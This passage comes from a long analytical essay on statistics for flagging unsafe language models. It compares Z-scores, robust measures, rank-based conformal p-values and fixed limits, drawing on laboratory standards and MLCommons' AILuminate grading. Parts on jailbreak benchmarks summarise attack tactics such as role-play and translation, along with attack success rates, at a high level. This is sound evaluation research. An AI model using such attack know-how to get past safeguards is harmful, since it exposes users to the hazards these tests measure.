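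However, the study does not provide a ready-made replacement for sigma flags. It treats prompts and judges as random effects, but the four language models as fixed categories. This is sensible with only four models, but it means the analysis neither shrinks their scores towards each other nor estimates how much language models in general differ.

### How much the usual intervals get wrong

The usual 95% interval for a pass rate is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on averages of many independent answers being roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It fails most obviously when scores are at or near 0 or 1. A model with a perfect score gets a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, which would mean its true rate is known to be exactly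 1. When a score is close to 0 or 1, the interval can extend past those limits.

They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. The Wilson interval, a 1927 formula designed for proportions, and a Bayesian interval both came close to their stated level at every size. A Bayesian interval combines the counts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst considers plausible beforehand. The prior here treated all pass rates as equally likely. For 100 passes in 100 questions, both intervals run from about 0.96 to 1.

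The simulation favoured the Bayesian interval because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution as its prior. But when Bowyer and colleagues tried true rates that did not match the prior, the Bayesian intervals were still generally no worse than the usual ones. In the simplest case the Wilson interval performed just as well, so the advantage there comes from using a method built for proportions, which need not be Bayesian.

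Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage when the questions were related. Only a beta-binomial model that accounted for groups of related questions had the right coverage at every size. Attack prompts often share templates, so this result probably matters more to a safety tester than the shortfall of 2.5 percentage points with 100 unrelated questions.

The UK AI Security Institute makes a broader case for hierarchical models in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a framework and software for fitting them to AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 results per test. In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 0.47 on coding and 0.84 on reasoning, with 95% intervals much wider than the conventional standard errors. The paper presents this difference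 as evidence that conventional methods are overconfident.

That comparison is unfair, because one standard error on either side of an estimate is only about a 68% interval. An ordinary 95% interval from the same coding results would run from 0.44 to 0.50, and the hierarchical model's runs from 0.44 to 0.49. With more than a thousand questions, the two methods agree. *HiBayES*, UK AISI's web summary, also reports that the framework found similar differences to conventional tests in a second example, which compares two models.

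The benefit should be greater when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* uses the same software to compare four methods, including one that repeatedly resamples whole groups of related results. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the resampling method's. Neither this work nor *HiBayES* examines how well the spread of a whole population can be estimated from a few dozen models, and a sigma flag depends on that estimate.

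### Two clumps and too few models

A single curve may have the wrong shape for the scores. If five models score 0.40 and five score 0.85, a beta distribution with the same mean and spread puts about a third of all models between 0.50 and 0.75, where there are none. A candidate at 0.625 would look average despite being unlike any model in the group. A normal curve fitted to the log-odds cannot match the two tight clusters either, because it has only one peak on that scale.

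The beta distribution can form two clumps only at 0 and 1, which happens when α and β are both below 1. Luettgau and colleagues found this shape useful for GAIA, a 165-task test of AI agents, where agents usually solved a given task on every attempt or on none. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a binomial one. But those clumps lay at the extremes, and they separated easy tasks from hard ones rather than safe models from unsafe ones.

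Defenders of this approach can reply with a mixture model, which fits a separate beta distribution to each clump and estimates what share of models belongs to each. This describes the ten scores above well, but it has five parameters instead of two. If the smaller clump in a reference set contained only four models, its spread would be hard to estimate. The tester would also have to decide which clump to use as the standard, since few people would want to pass a model because it is typical of the unsafe clump.

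The prior for how much models differ can also affect the result when there are only ten or thirty models, whereas data from hundreds would outweigh any reasonable prior. In their comparison of two models, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior that puts 95% of its weight on a standard deviation below 0.2 in log-odds. This did little harm because each model had answered thousands of questions. But the ten invented scores have a standard deviation of about 2.2, and the same prior would pull the estimated spread far below that, making ordinary weak models look like outliers. Ford and colleagues' prior for the spread of prompts and judges is much looser. Applied to the spread of language models, it would give a standard deviation above 2.2 a probability of about 11%.

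Luettgau and colleagues answer that a Bayesian analyst at least has to state the assumptions openly, so others can criticise them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software library for small AI evaluations, grants that Bayesian methods offer more principled inference in small studies, but uses methods without priors and leaves a Bayesian version for future work.

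The practical safeguard is a sensitivity check, which means fitting several plausible curves and priors and seeing whether the flag changes. For the candidate, it doesn't change. The normal, log-odds and beta curves all put between 10% and 14% of models below it, so with any of them the candidate would trigger a flag meant for the worst 16% but not one meant for the worst 2.3%.

A candidate with a pass rate of 0.30 would get the stricter flag under the normal curve, which puts about 1% of models below it, but not under the log-odds version, which puts 3% below it, or the beta distribution, which puts 4%. The latter two fit the scores better because they allow for a long tail of very weak models, which also makes a pass rate of 0.30 less unusual.

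## The case for ranks and robust statistics

The normal, log-odds and beta curves give different estimates of how rare a pass rate of 0.30 is, and ten scores are too few to show which curve is right. With so few models, many statisticians would rather not choose a curve. They would assume as little as possible about the shape of the scores and rely on where most of the scores lie and how the models rank, which a small sample shows fairly well.

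### The median and the MAD

The median of the ten invented reference scores is 0.975, halfway between the fifth and the sixth. A measure of spread to go with it starts from each score's distance from the median, ignoring the sign. In order of size, the distances are:

0.005, 0.005, 0.015, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.075, 0.275, 0.775

The middle of this list is 0.025, and statisticians call it the median absolute deviation (MAD). To make it comparable with a standard deviation they multiply it by 1.4826. In a normal distribution half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the middle, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. The scaled MAD here is about 0.037, and the candidate's robust Z-score is:

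(0.60 − 0.975) / 0.037 ≈ −10.1

The plain Z-score was −1.07.

The factor 1.4826 is correct only if scores follow a bell curve, an assumption the method is supposed to avoid. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) gives the general rule of dividing by the 0.75 quantile of whatever distribution the analyst assumes. For scores spread evenly over a range, the factor would be about 1.15. A wrong factor rescales every score equally, so it cannot change which models look worst, but it can move a model across a threshold.

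The two Z-scores differ so much because the mean and standard deviation have a low breakdown point, which is the smallest share of the data that must be replaced to push an estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing one value is enough for either of them. The median and the MAD break down only when about half the values are bad, and Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) note in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* that no method can do better, because the clean data have to be in the majority. Pass rates lie between 0 and 1, so a single model can move the mean of ten pass rates by at most 0.1, but its effect on the standard deviation can be much more serious.

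### Masking

Rousseeuw and Hubert give an example in which somebody measures a length five times, gets values between 6.25 and 6.34, and writes down one of them as 63.1 instead of 6.31. The error raises the mean from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. Because both increased, the Z-score of the wrong value is only 1.79, well below their cutoff of 2.5. Its robust score is 1277.5. This effect, in which extreme values distort the mean and standard deviation so much that they no longer look unusual, is called masking. The opposite error, in which outliers make good values look like outliers, is called swamping.

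1.79 is the highest Z-score that any one of five values can have, however far it is from the others. For n values the maximum is (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.85 for ten. A rule that deletes outliers more than three standard deviations from the mean will therefore never remove anything from a ten-model reference set.

The candidate is not a member of the reference set, so its own Z-score has no such limit, but the worst reference models can still mask it:

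| Reference set | Plain Z-score | Robust Z-score |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models | −1.07 | −10.1 |
| Without the model at 0.20 | −3.5 | −12.8 |
| Without the models at 0.20 and 0.70 | −10.8 | −17.3 |

Adding one very unsafe model to the reference set gives an unremarkable plain Z-score to a candidate that any usual threshold would otherwise flag. The robust score also changes, but it is far past every threshold in all three rows. The plain Z-score is perverse as a safety test because adding a terrible model to the reference set improves the scores of other bad models.

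Leys, Ley and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting outliers*, recommend the MAD to psychologists for this reason. They found that the usual way to detect outliers was still to set limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, although the mean and standard deviation are themselves particularly sensitive to outliers.

### Ties and long tails

The MAD has two weaknesses of its own, and safety scores are prone to both. One is that it falls to zero when more than half the models have the same score, because more than half the distances from the median are then zero. garak's standard deviation is zero only when every model in its bag of models has the same score.

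In *Ethical Risks in Deploying Large Language Models*, for example, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) attacked seven models with role-playing scenarios on topics such as organ trading, using 24 attempts per model. Four models had an attack-success rate of 100%, and the other three had 96%, 63% and 38%. The median is 100% and the MAD is zero, so any model that differs from the median is infinitely far from it when distance is measured in MADs, even the one that resisted a single attempt out of 24. The standard deviation is still usable. It is about 25 percentage points, which puts the safest model about 1.9 standard deviations better than the mean.

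Skewed scores cause a different problem. The MAD reflects the central half of the models, which on a fairly easy test all score close to the top, so it understates the spread when there is a long lower tail. Suppose that failure rates follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and larger ones become steadily rarer, with an average low enough that the upper limit of 100% hardly matters. A robust threshold of 2 would then flag 12% of models and a threshold of 3 would flag 5.9%, compared with 2.3% and 0.13% under a normal distribution. In the invented set, a threshold of −2 flags everything below about 0.90, which includes three of the ten reference models, one of which resisted 90 out of 100 attacks.

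### Repairs

One fix is to use a separate MAD for each side of the median. The five models below 0.975 lie 0.005, 0.025, 0.075, 0.275 and 0.775 away from it, so the lower MAD is 0.075, or 0.111 after scaling. The candidate's score becomes −3.4, and the model at 0.90 is well within the limits. But the lower MAD depends on only five models, and it equals the middle one's distance from the median. If the model at 0.90 had scored 0.80 instead, the candidate's score would be −1.4.

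Another is Qn, which sorts the distances between all pairs of models and picks a value about a quarter of the way up, so it needs no centre. Ten models make 45 pairs, and the formula picks the 15th smallest distance, here 0.03. Multiplying by 2.22 makes it comparable with a standard deviation and gives 0.067. Leyder, Raymaekers and colleagues (2024) point out in *RobPy*, which describes a software package for these methods, that Qn is much more efficient than the MAD. In large normal samples, the MAD needs about 2.7 times as many values as the standard deviation to be equally precise, while Qn needs only 1.2 times as many.

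Qn does not solve the problem of ties, however. Six tied models out of ten are enough to make the MAD zero, and they also make Qn zero because they produce 15 pairs with a distance of zero. Qn is also zero for the seven models in the medical-ethics test. And since it gives a single measure of spread for both sides of the distribution, it does not solve the problem of the long tail either.

| Yardstick | Size | Candidate's score | A threshold of −2 flags pass rates below |
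|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, from the mean | 0.252 | −1.07 | 0.36 |
| Scaled MAD, from the median | 0.037 | −10.1 | 0.90 |
| Scaled MAD of the lower half, from the median | 0.111 | −3.4 | 0.75 |
| Qn, from the median | 0.067 | −5.6 | 0.84 |

Boxplots can flag models without Z-scores. The ordinary version uses the quartiles, which cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. It flags any score that is below the lower quartile or above the upper one by more than 1.5 times the distance between them. For the invented set, the quartiles are about 0.91 and 1.00, and the lower limit is 0.785. The candidate falls below this limit, as do the models at 0.70 and 0.20. Rousseeuw and Hubert warn that on asymmetric data this rule typically flags many regular values.

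The skew-adjusted boxplot stretches the limit on the side with the longer tail. It measures skewness with the medcouple, a robust statistic that runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the longer tail is on the left. In that case the lower limit, in the formula that Leyder and colleagues give, is:

Q1 − 1.5 × e^(−3MC) × (Q3 − Q1)

Here Q1 and Q3 are the quartiles and MC is the medcouple. The invented scores have a medcouple of −0.67, which makes the tail allowance more than seven times as long and puts the limit at −0.03. A pass rate cannot be negative, so the rule would not flag even a model that failed every attack. The correction is far too large for ten scores crowded near the top of the scale.

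These rules disagree because they handle the two weak reference models differently. The MAD is largely unaffected by them, while the skew-adjusted boxplot treats them as a sign that a long tail is expected. Ignoring an outlier is clearly right when it is a length that someone recorded wrongly, but a language model with a pass rate of 0.20 is a real model that people may be using.

I would therefore not call either answer wrong.

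A tester who wants to know whether the candidate resists attacks as well as the well-defended majority should use the −10, and the −1.07 would mislead them. But the −10 is useless for estimating how rare such weak models are, because a normal curve would convert it to a probability far below one in a billion, even though one of the ten reference models did worse.

### Ranks and conformal p-values

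Ranks are a better measure of how rare a score is. The candidate did worse than nine of the ten reference models and better than one, which puts it at the 10th percentile. Converting the scores to log-odds, or rescaling them in any other way that keeps the models in order, would not change this. Ranks can also be computed when scores are tied, even if most of the group has a perfect score.

The conformal p-value turns the rank into a probability:

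p = (1 + number of reference models at least as bad) / (n + 1)

Here n is the size of the reference set. For the candidate, p is (1 + 1)/11, or 0.18. The formula adds one because it counts the candidate as one of the 11 models. If the models are exchangeable, meaning that before the test every ordering of their scores was equally likely, the candidate is equally likely to take any of the 11 places, so its chance of being among the worst two is exactly 2/11. This argument does not depend on the shape of the score distribution, and it holds for any number of models. When scores can tie, the p-value is conservative, as *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains.

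The scoring rule must also be independent of the models it compares, a condition *ConfHit* (2026) includes in its definition. If a tester dropped every prompt the reference models did poorly on and then tested the candidate on the rest, the comparison would be unfair.

The candidate's 0.18 is close to the 10% to 14% from the fitted curves, so the ranks agree with the plain Z-score, not the MAD, about how rare the candidate's score is. A flag meant for the worst 16% of models would narrowly miss the candidate.

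Ranks are general, but they ignore how far apart the scores are. Any candidate from 0.20 up to just below 0.70 would get the same p-value, 0.18. One that failed every attack would get 1/11, or 0.09, so a tester with ten reference models can never reach the conventional 5% level, which takes at least 19. With 23, no p-value can fall below 1/24, or 0.042. A normal curve puts 2.3% of scores more than two standard deviations below the mean and 0.13% more than three below. Ranks need 43 reference models to reach the first figure and about 740 to reach the second. Defenders of ranks can answer that a normal curve only appears to do better. Ten models contain very little information about the worst 2% of all models, and any precise figure for them comes from the method's assumptions.

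Ranks can also be less stable than they look, especially when they come from an average over several tests. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards. It checked whether the model with the better average also won on most tasks, led by more than a negligible margin, and kept its lead when a few tasks were removed. More than half of the pairs failed at least one check. On the one leaderboard where Oh varied the number of models, failures were most common among the top ten and became less common as Oh added weaker models. This is mildly reassuring for a safety flag, which concerns the bottom of the ranking, where gaps tend to be wider.

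### Unlucky reference sets

The guarantee behind a conformal p-value holds on average over the reference sets a tester might have drawn. Bates and colleagues stress that this may not satisfy a tester who plans to use one set many times. Suppose the tester flags any model that scores below all 23 reference models. The false-alarm rate averages 1/24, or 4.2%. But if the 23 happen to include no weak models, their lowest score will be unusually high, and the tester will flag too many ordinary models for as long as the set is in use. In one reference set out of 20, the false-alarm rate exceeds 12%.

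Sharing a reference set also makes the candidates' p-values dependent on one another. Bates and colleagues prove that this invalidates Fisher's test, a common check for whether a batch contains any outliers, which combines all the p-values into one. In large samples with three times as many candidates as reference points, the test's false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items, remains valid on average but has almost no power with a small reference set. With ten candidates, 23 reference models and a 5% limit, it flags no candidates unless at least nine score below the entire reference set.

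Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen fraction of reference sets, such as 95%, though tests that use them miss more true outliers. They connect these p-values to an older idea, the tolerance limits that Samuel Wilks introduced. A tolerance limit bounds at least a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. The simplest one is the worst score in the sample.

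The arithmetic is short. If 5% of all models lie below some score, each independently drawn reference model has a 95% chance of lying above it, and all n do so with probability 0.95^n. For the worst reference score to bound 95% of models with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%. It is 5.1% for 58 models and 4.8% for 59, so the answer is 59. Smaller sets support weaker statements:

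| Reference models | Smallest possible p-value | Share of models that the worst score bounds, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 74% |
| 23 | 0.042 | 88% |
| 30 | 0.032 | 90% |
| 59 | 0.017 | 95% |
| 119 | 0.008 | 97.5% |

The 88% figure for 23 models is another way to state the false-alarm result, since an unlucky set of that size leaves up to 12% of ordinary models below its worst member. The calculation assumes independent draws from one population, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

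A limit set by the worst model is also not robust at all, because it depends on a single score, which is 0.20 in the invented set. A tester could use the second-worst score instead, here 0.70, but would then need 93 models to bound 95% of the population with the same confidence.

### Reference intervals in medicine

Clinical laboratories have a similar problem when they print a normal range, or reference interval, beside a blood-test result. The range usually contains the middle 95% of results from healthy people. *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory*, a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, gives the protocol for setting it. According to the statistics software company NCSS, the guideline promotes three methods: assuming a normal distribution, reading percentiles directly from the sorted results, and using robust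 estimates.

CLSI's *Verification of Reference Intervals in the Medical Laboratory Implementation Guide* states that a standard study needs 120 people. With 120 sorted results, the 2.5th percentile is roughly the third lowest, so the limit does not depend on a single person. Wilks's formula gives almost the same number for bounding 97.5% of a population with 95% confidence.

Few laboratories can easily recruit 120 healthy volunteers for every test, so CLSI lets them adopt an interval established elsewhere and check it on a small group, such as 20 people, if the populations and sample collection methods are comparable. Testers of language models could do the same. Two dozen models are too few to locate the worst 2.5%, but they could show whether a limit from a much larger survey was badly wrong.

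The analogy is limited because garak doesn't require the models in its bag to be safe. It chooses them by recency, size, provider and openness. Doctors choose healthy people for their reference group, so a result outside the interval is a departure from health and not merely from the average.

### Proficiency testing in laboratories

Proficiency testing is even closer to a sigma flag. An organiser sends the same material to many laboratories to measure and gives each result a Z-score. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers the statistics in its standard 13528. The current edition treats a Z-score beyond 2 as a reason to investigate and one of 3 or more as a signal for corrective action (ISO, 2022). It makes only minor changes to the previous edition, which explains how to choose the centre and standard deviation used to calculate the score (ISO, 2015).

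When the centre and spread are estimated from the participants' own results, ISO prefers robust estimates to deleting outliers first. It accepts the median and the scaled MAD as simple choices, and recommends Qn and related methods when more than a fifth of the results may be discrepant. The standard does not require organisers to prove that the scores are normally distributed. They should look at the data to check that the results form one clump and are roughly symmetrical, at least after a transformation such as taking logarithms. If there are two clumps, they should find out why before grading participants.

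ISO assumes that competent laboratories produce a roughly normal cluster of results and that laboratories outside it have made mistakes. This is reasonable when they are measuring the lead in a sample, because the sample contains a definite amount. But there is no single pass rate that every language model ought to have, so a tester who borrows the method has to decide that the cluster at the top represents competence.

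The standard also covers cases where the spread used to scale scores is too small or too large. Rounding so coarse that more than half the results are identical spoils the robust estimates, so the standard suggests asking for more decimal places. Models that all truly score 1.00 would need a harder test instead. For a very small spread, the standard recommends a minimum, as garak uses, but derives it from what matters in practice. In one scheme, laboratories count the threads in a fabric, and errors of less than four threads per centimetre are insignificant. The organiser sets the minimum spread at 1.3, so that an error has to reach about four threads before the Z-score reaches 3.

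A maximum matters just as much, because it prevents masking. ISO describes a water test in which the sample contained 4.0 micrograms per litre of a regulated substance. The participants' robust mean was 3.2 and their standard deviation was 1.1, so the lower limit, set three standard deviations below the mean, was just below zero. A laboratory that found none of the substance would have passed. The organiser therefore failed any result below a tenth of the true amount, whatever its Z-score.

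Estimates of both spread and centre are uncertain in small groups. ISO warns that with 20 participants and normal data, the standard deviation can vary by about 30% either way from one round to the next. The MAD would vary more. ISO estimates the standard error of the centre as 1.25 times the robust standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants, and treats it as negligible if it is below 0.3 of the yardstick. When the yardstick is that same standard deviation, this takes at least 18 participants, so a reference set of two dozen is large enough but one of ten is not.

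More participants would not fix the other faults that ISO lists. Limits derived from the group's results pass a roughly constant proportion of the group, so they cannot show that the whole group is poor, and they give good participants bad scores when the whole group is good. They also don't usefully indicate whether a result is fit for any purpose. ISO considers it generally inappropriate to use a method that deliberately gives a fixed proportion of results an action signal. That objection applies to a percentile cutoff at least as strongly as to a Z-score, since a percentile cutoff always flags a fixed proportion, such as the worst 5%.

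For schemes with few participants, ISO cites advice from international chemistry bodies not to base the yardstick on the spread of results in a single round, and to take the correct value from an independent measurement. Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006), in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*, also want scores to show participants when they must improve to meet their customers' needs, and they consider it unsafe to replace expert judgement with inflexible rules. A tester with 10 or 20 language models who followed this advice would decide in advance how many attacks may succeed, and would use the reference set mainly to check that a competent developer can meet that limit.

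## The case for fixed limits and ratios to a reference system

A tester who decides in advance how many attacks may succeed does not need to know how other models' scores are distributed. Educators call this approach criterion-referenced grading because it compares each result with a fixed standard. Norm-referenced grading, or grading on a curve, compares each result with those of a group, as Z-scores and percentile ranks do.

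Lewis and Sauro apply both methods in *Grading Scales for the UX-Lite* to a questionnaire about how useful and easy to use people find software. Their reference group has 289 products and websites. The lowest-scoring product, Adobe Illustrator, gets a D on the fixed scale and an F on the curve. The median one, Walmart's website, gets a B on the fixed scale and a C on the curve. Every product could earn an A on the fixed scale, but roughly the bottom 15% always get an F on the curve.

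Supporters of fixed limits want to judge each model's safety on a fixed scale. The harm a model can do depends on how many attacks succeed against it, so an average score doesn't show that a model is safe if every model is unsafe. Scoring models relative to each other can also hide progress. If every developer halved its model's failure rate, the standard deviation and every distance from the mean would also halve, so no Z-score would change.

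### How AILuminate grades a system

AILuminate is a family of safety tests from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that builds AI benchmarks. Its main test, version 1.0 in English, sends a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. The prompts imitate naive or moderately knowledgeable users, not expert attackers. A panel of language models then judges which answers violate a written standard. The score is the percentage of violating answers, so lower is better, and most grades depend on a ratio:

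ratio = system's violation rate / reference violation rate

The reference rate comes from the two best "accessible" systems, which *AILuminate* (2025) defines as having relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons uses the worse of their two rates, overall and for each hazard, which guarantees that at least two accessible systems earn a Good or better.

MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a report on Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives the resulting limits for each hazard. Two of them look like this:

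| Grade | Rule | Violations allowed, hate | Violations allowed, indiscriminate weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% violations | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Very Good | at most 0.5 times the reference rate | 5.6% | 12.2% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 16.7% | 36.6% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times | 33.3% | 73.2% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | no limit | no limit |

The boundary between Fair and Poor is three times the reference rate, so the reference rates must be about 11.1% for hate and 24.4% for weapons. Suppose a chatbot gives violating answers to 300 of the 1,000 prompts on each hazard, a rate of 30%. Its ratio to the reference is 30/11.1, or 2.7, for hate, which is Fair, and 30/24.4, or 1.2, for weapons, which is Good. The calculation doesn't use a standard deviation or assume that the scores follow a particular distribution. Adding a very unsafe model to the comparison would not change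 either grade.

The invented candidate failed 40 of 100 attacks. If the accessible systems in its reference set were the models with pass rates of 0.97 and 0.95, the reference rate would be 5%, the candidate's ratio would be 8, and its grade would be Poor. Any other pair from the best eight models would give the same grade, unless both had perfect scores, which would make the formula divide by zero.

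AILuminate combines fixed limits with ratios to a reference system. Only the limit for its Excellent grade does not depend on other systems. The other limits are set relative to reference systems, but MLCommons does not recalculate them for every new system, and it used the same ones for QwQ 32B as for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Once published, they work as fixed limits, so if every developer halved its violations, the grades would improve. According to *AILuminate*, the reference systems are likely to get better over time, which would raise the standard in later versions.

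MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English results for 15 systems. None is Excellent, four are Very Good, eight are Good, two are Fair and one is Poor. Good is the hardest grade to interpret because the reports describe it as a competitive level of safety, while MLCommons elsewhere calls it the minimum acceptable level. A chatbot that gives violating answers to 30% of prompts about weapons of mass destruction may have been competitive with small open models, but few people would call it acceptable. The limits are loosest where the reference systems are weakest, whereas limits based on harm would presumably be stricter for weapons than for hate.

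### The jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons tests resistance to deliberate attacks separately. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of the organization's jailbreak benchmark, which tested 39 text systems on 1,200 AILuminate prompts, then tested them again with every prompt rewritten using each of several attack tactics, such as role-play and translation. The main result is the Resilience Gap, the share of non-violating answers before the attacks minus the share under attack. On average the share fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a gap of about 20 percentage points.

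MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* graded 39 systems before and under attack, using one small open-weight model as the reference. The grade limits were the same in both rounds and imply a reference rate of about 15.4%. Under attack, 35 of the systems got a lower grade, and none did better than Good. Z-scores calculated separately for each round would not have shown this general decline.

The gap can mislead when reported without the underlying scores, because a system that is already unsafe has less room to get worse under attack. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 hazards, 6.4 points, but also the lowest share of non-violating answers under attack, 52.9%. Hate had the largest gap, 25.7 points, yet the systems still gave non-violating answers 63.2% of the time.

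In February 2026 MLCommons released a new methodology that starts from a taxonomy of attacks. The current version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), came out in October and still lists the resilience gap among its keywords.

### When the reference is nearly perfect

Ratios become unstable when the reference rate is close to zero. Suppose the reference system gives either two or four violating answers to the 1,000 prompts for a hazard. AILuminate's rules would then grade other systems as follows:

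| Grade | Violations per 1,000 if the reference has 2 | Violations per 1,000 if the reference has 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Very Good | none possible | 2 |
| Good | 2 | 3–5 |
| Fair | 3–5 | 6–11 |
| Poor | 6 or more | 12 or more |

Two extra violations by the reference system raise the grade of every system with between 2 and 11 violations. A difference that small often arises by chance. If the reference system's true rate were 3 in 1,000, it would have two or fewer violations in about 42% of tests and four or more in about 35%. In 5% of tests it would have none, and the ratio would be undefined. If MLCommons treated that ratio as infinite, a system with one violation would be Excellent and a system with two would be Poor.

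Defenders of ratios can answer that the reference systems' violation rates are well above zero, with implied rates in the English test from 11% for hate to 24% for weapons. At 11%, sampling error in the reference moves the upper limit for Good between roughly 14% and 20%, which matters only for systems near the boundary. The overall grade is steadier because it uses all 12,000 prompts. If the reference systems' rates do approach zero, MLCommons could set a minimum reference rate, as garak does for its standard deviation, or drop the ratio and state the limits as percentages. Both options would require someone to decide how many violations are acceptable.

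### Two models and an imperfect judge

The standard also depends on very few systems. Gemma 2 9b, a small open model from Google, earned a grade of Very Good in English, so its violation rate was at most half the reference rate. It was apparently the better of the two reference systems, and the other one set the standard. If MLCommons had used Gemma's rate instead, the reference rate would have fallen by at least half, and the other system's grade would have dropped from Good to Fair or worse.

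There are good reasons to use the second-best system anyway. A chatbot can score well by refusing everything, and MLCommons acknowledges that AILuminate does not measure usefulness. Using the worse of two rates prevents one such system from setting the standard alone. For the overall grade, adding accessible systems to the pool can only tighten the standard or leave it unchanged, whereas adding a bad model to a reference set makes a Z-score more lenient. A standard set by a free, open model with only 9 billion parameters should also be achievable for a company with a much larger budget.

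The cut-offs of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 are judgements, and a system's safety doesn't change abruptly when its ratio goes from 1.49 to 1.51. The same is true of garak's and AdversaryPilot's cut-offs of −1 and 2. A ratio is at least easier to argue about, because a buyer can understand "three times as many violations as a free model" without knowing statistics.

Errors by the judge are a more serious problem. *AILuminate* names them as the largest observed source of error and warns that a system's error band can span several grades. It argues that the effect on grades is substantially reduced because the same bias affects the reference systems. That is true of missed violations, since the ratios do not change if the judge misses a fifth of every system's violations.

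Taking the ratio to a reference system does not cancel out a judge's false alarms. The AILuminate judge is more prone to these because MLCommons designed it to miss as few violations as possible. Suppose the true violation rates are 2% for the reference and 8% for a new system, a ratio of 4 and a grade of Poor. If the judge wrongly marks 10% of safe answers as violations, the measured rates become 11.8% and 17.2%. The ratio falls to 1.46, and the new system gets a Good.

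The judge in version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark was much less accurate. On a test set of attack prompts, it missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly marked 29.7% of safe answers as violations. At that rate, a system that never gave a violating answer would have a measured violation rate of 29.7% and a grade of Fair. At least two systems earned a Good under attack, so the judge must have wrongly marked a smaller share of their safe answers. Its error rate evidently varies from system to system, so comparing each system with the reference does not cancel it out. MLCommons considered these error rates unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

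### Harder attacks and outdated limits

Supporters of relative grades object that a fixed limit means little unless we know how strong the attacks are. In one of the exploratory studies in *AILuminate*, PRISM Eval, a company that tests AI systems, used an automatic search to improve its attack prompts and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. The same chatbot would pass a 10% limit against the original prompts but fail it against the improved ones. Lewis and Sauro describe a similar problem with software usability scores. They consider 80 a reasonable goal for many products but probably unrealistic for a spreadsheet, since Excel scored 65.5 and 69.1 in their two surveys.

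Limits can also become too easy to meet. Developers learn to block well-known attacks, and a system may then pass an old test while failing against new ones. MLCommons addresses this by tying every official score to a version of the test and requiring developers to label results from retired versions as obsolete. It also plans to update the jailbreak benchmark regularly with new attacks. Updates keep the limits relevant, but scores from different versions are no longer directly comparable.

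A ratio can adjust for difficulty if the tester also runs the reference systems on the new attacks, but it adjusts too much when the attacks are very strong. Once the reference rate is above a third, no system can have three times as many violations, so none can be graded Poor. Above two thirds, none can be graded Fair either. If the reference failed 78% of the time, a chatbot that failed every time would have a ratio of 1.28 and a grade of Good. Like a Z-score, a ratio can give an unsafe system a good grade when the systems it is compared with are also unsafe. Garak's solution, counting the lower of an absolute and a relative grade, would help here too.

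### Release, procurement and regressions

The decision to release a model is the clearest case for a fixed limit. The developer should set a limit for each hazard before the test, based on how much harm a failure could do. Goel and colleagues suggest a maximum Resilience Gap for each hazard, but a limit on violations under attack would be safer, because an unsafe system can have a small gap. They also caution that their grades do not measure the risk from a persistent attacker.

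For the most dangerous uses, a developer could set a minimum for what it costs an attacker to get a model's help, which reflects the threat more directly than a violation rate does. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by the cost of reliably getting each one to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The developer could set this minimum without a reference group, but would have to measure the cost again as attacks improve.

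Failing a fixed limit is a good reason to delay a release, but passing is weaker evidence that a model is safe. MLCommons warns that its tests have only "negative predictive power", so a model with a good result may still have critical weaknesses that the tests did not find.

Buyers have more use for comparisons, because they have to choose among existing products. A sensible buyer would first exclude any product that breaks a fixed limit, then compare the rest on the same version of the same test. The buyer should also check which configuration the grade applies to, since Mistral Large earned a Fair on the English test without a filter on its answers and a Good with one.

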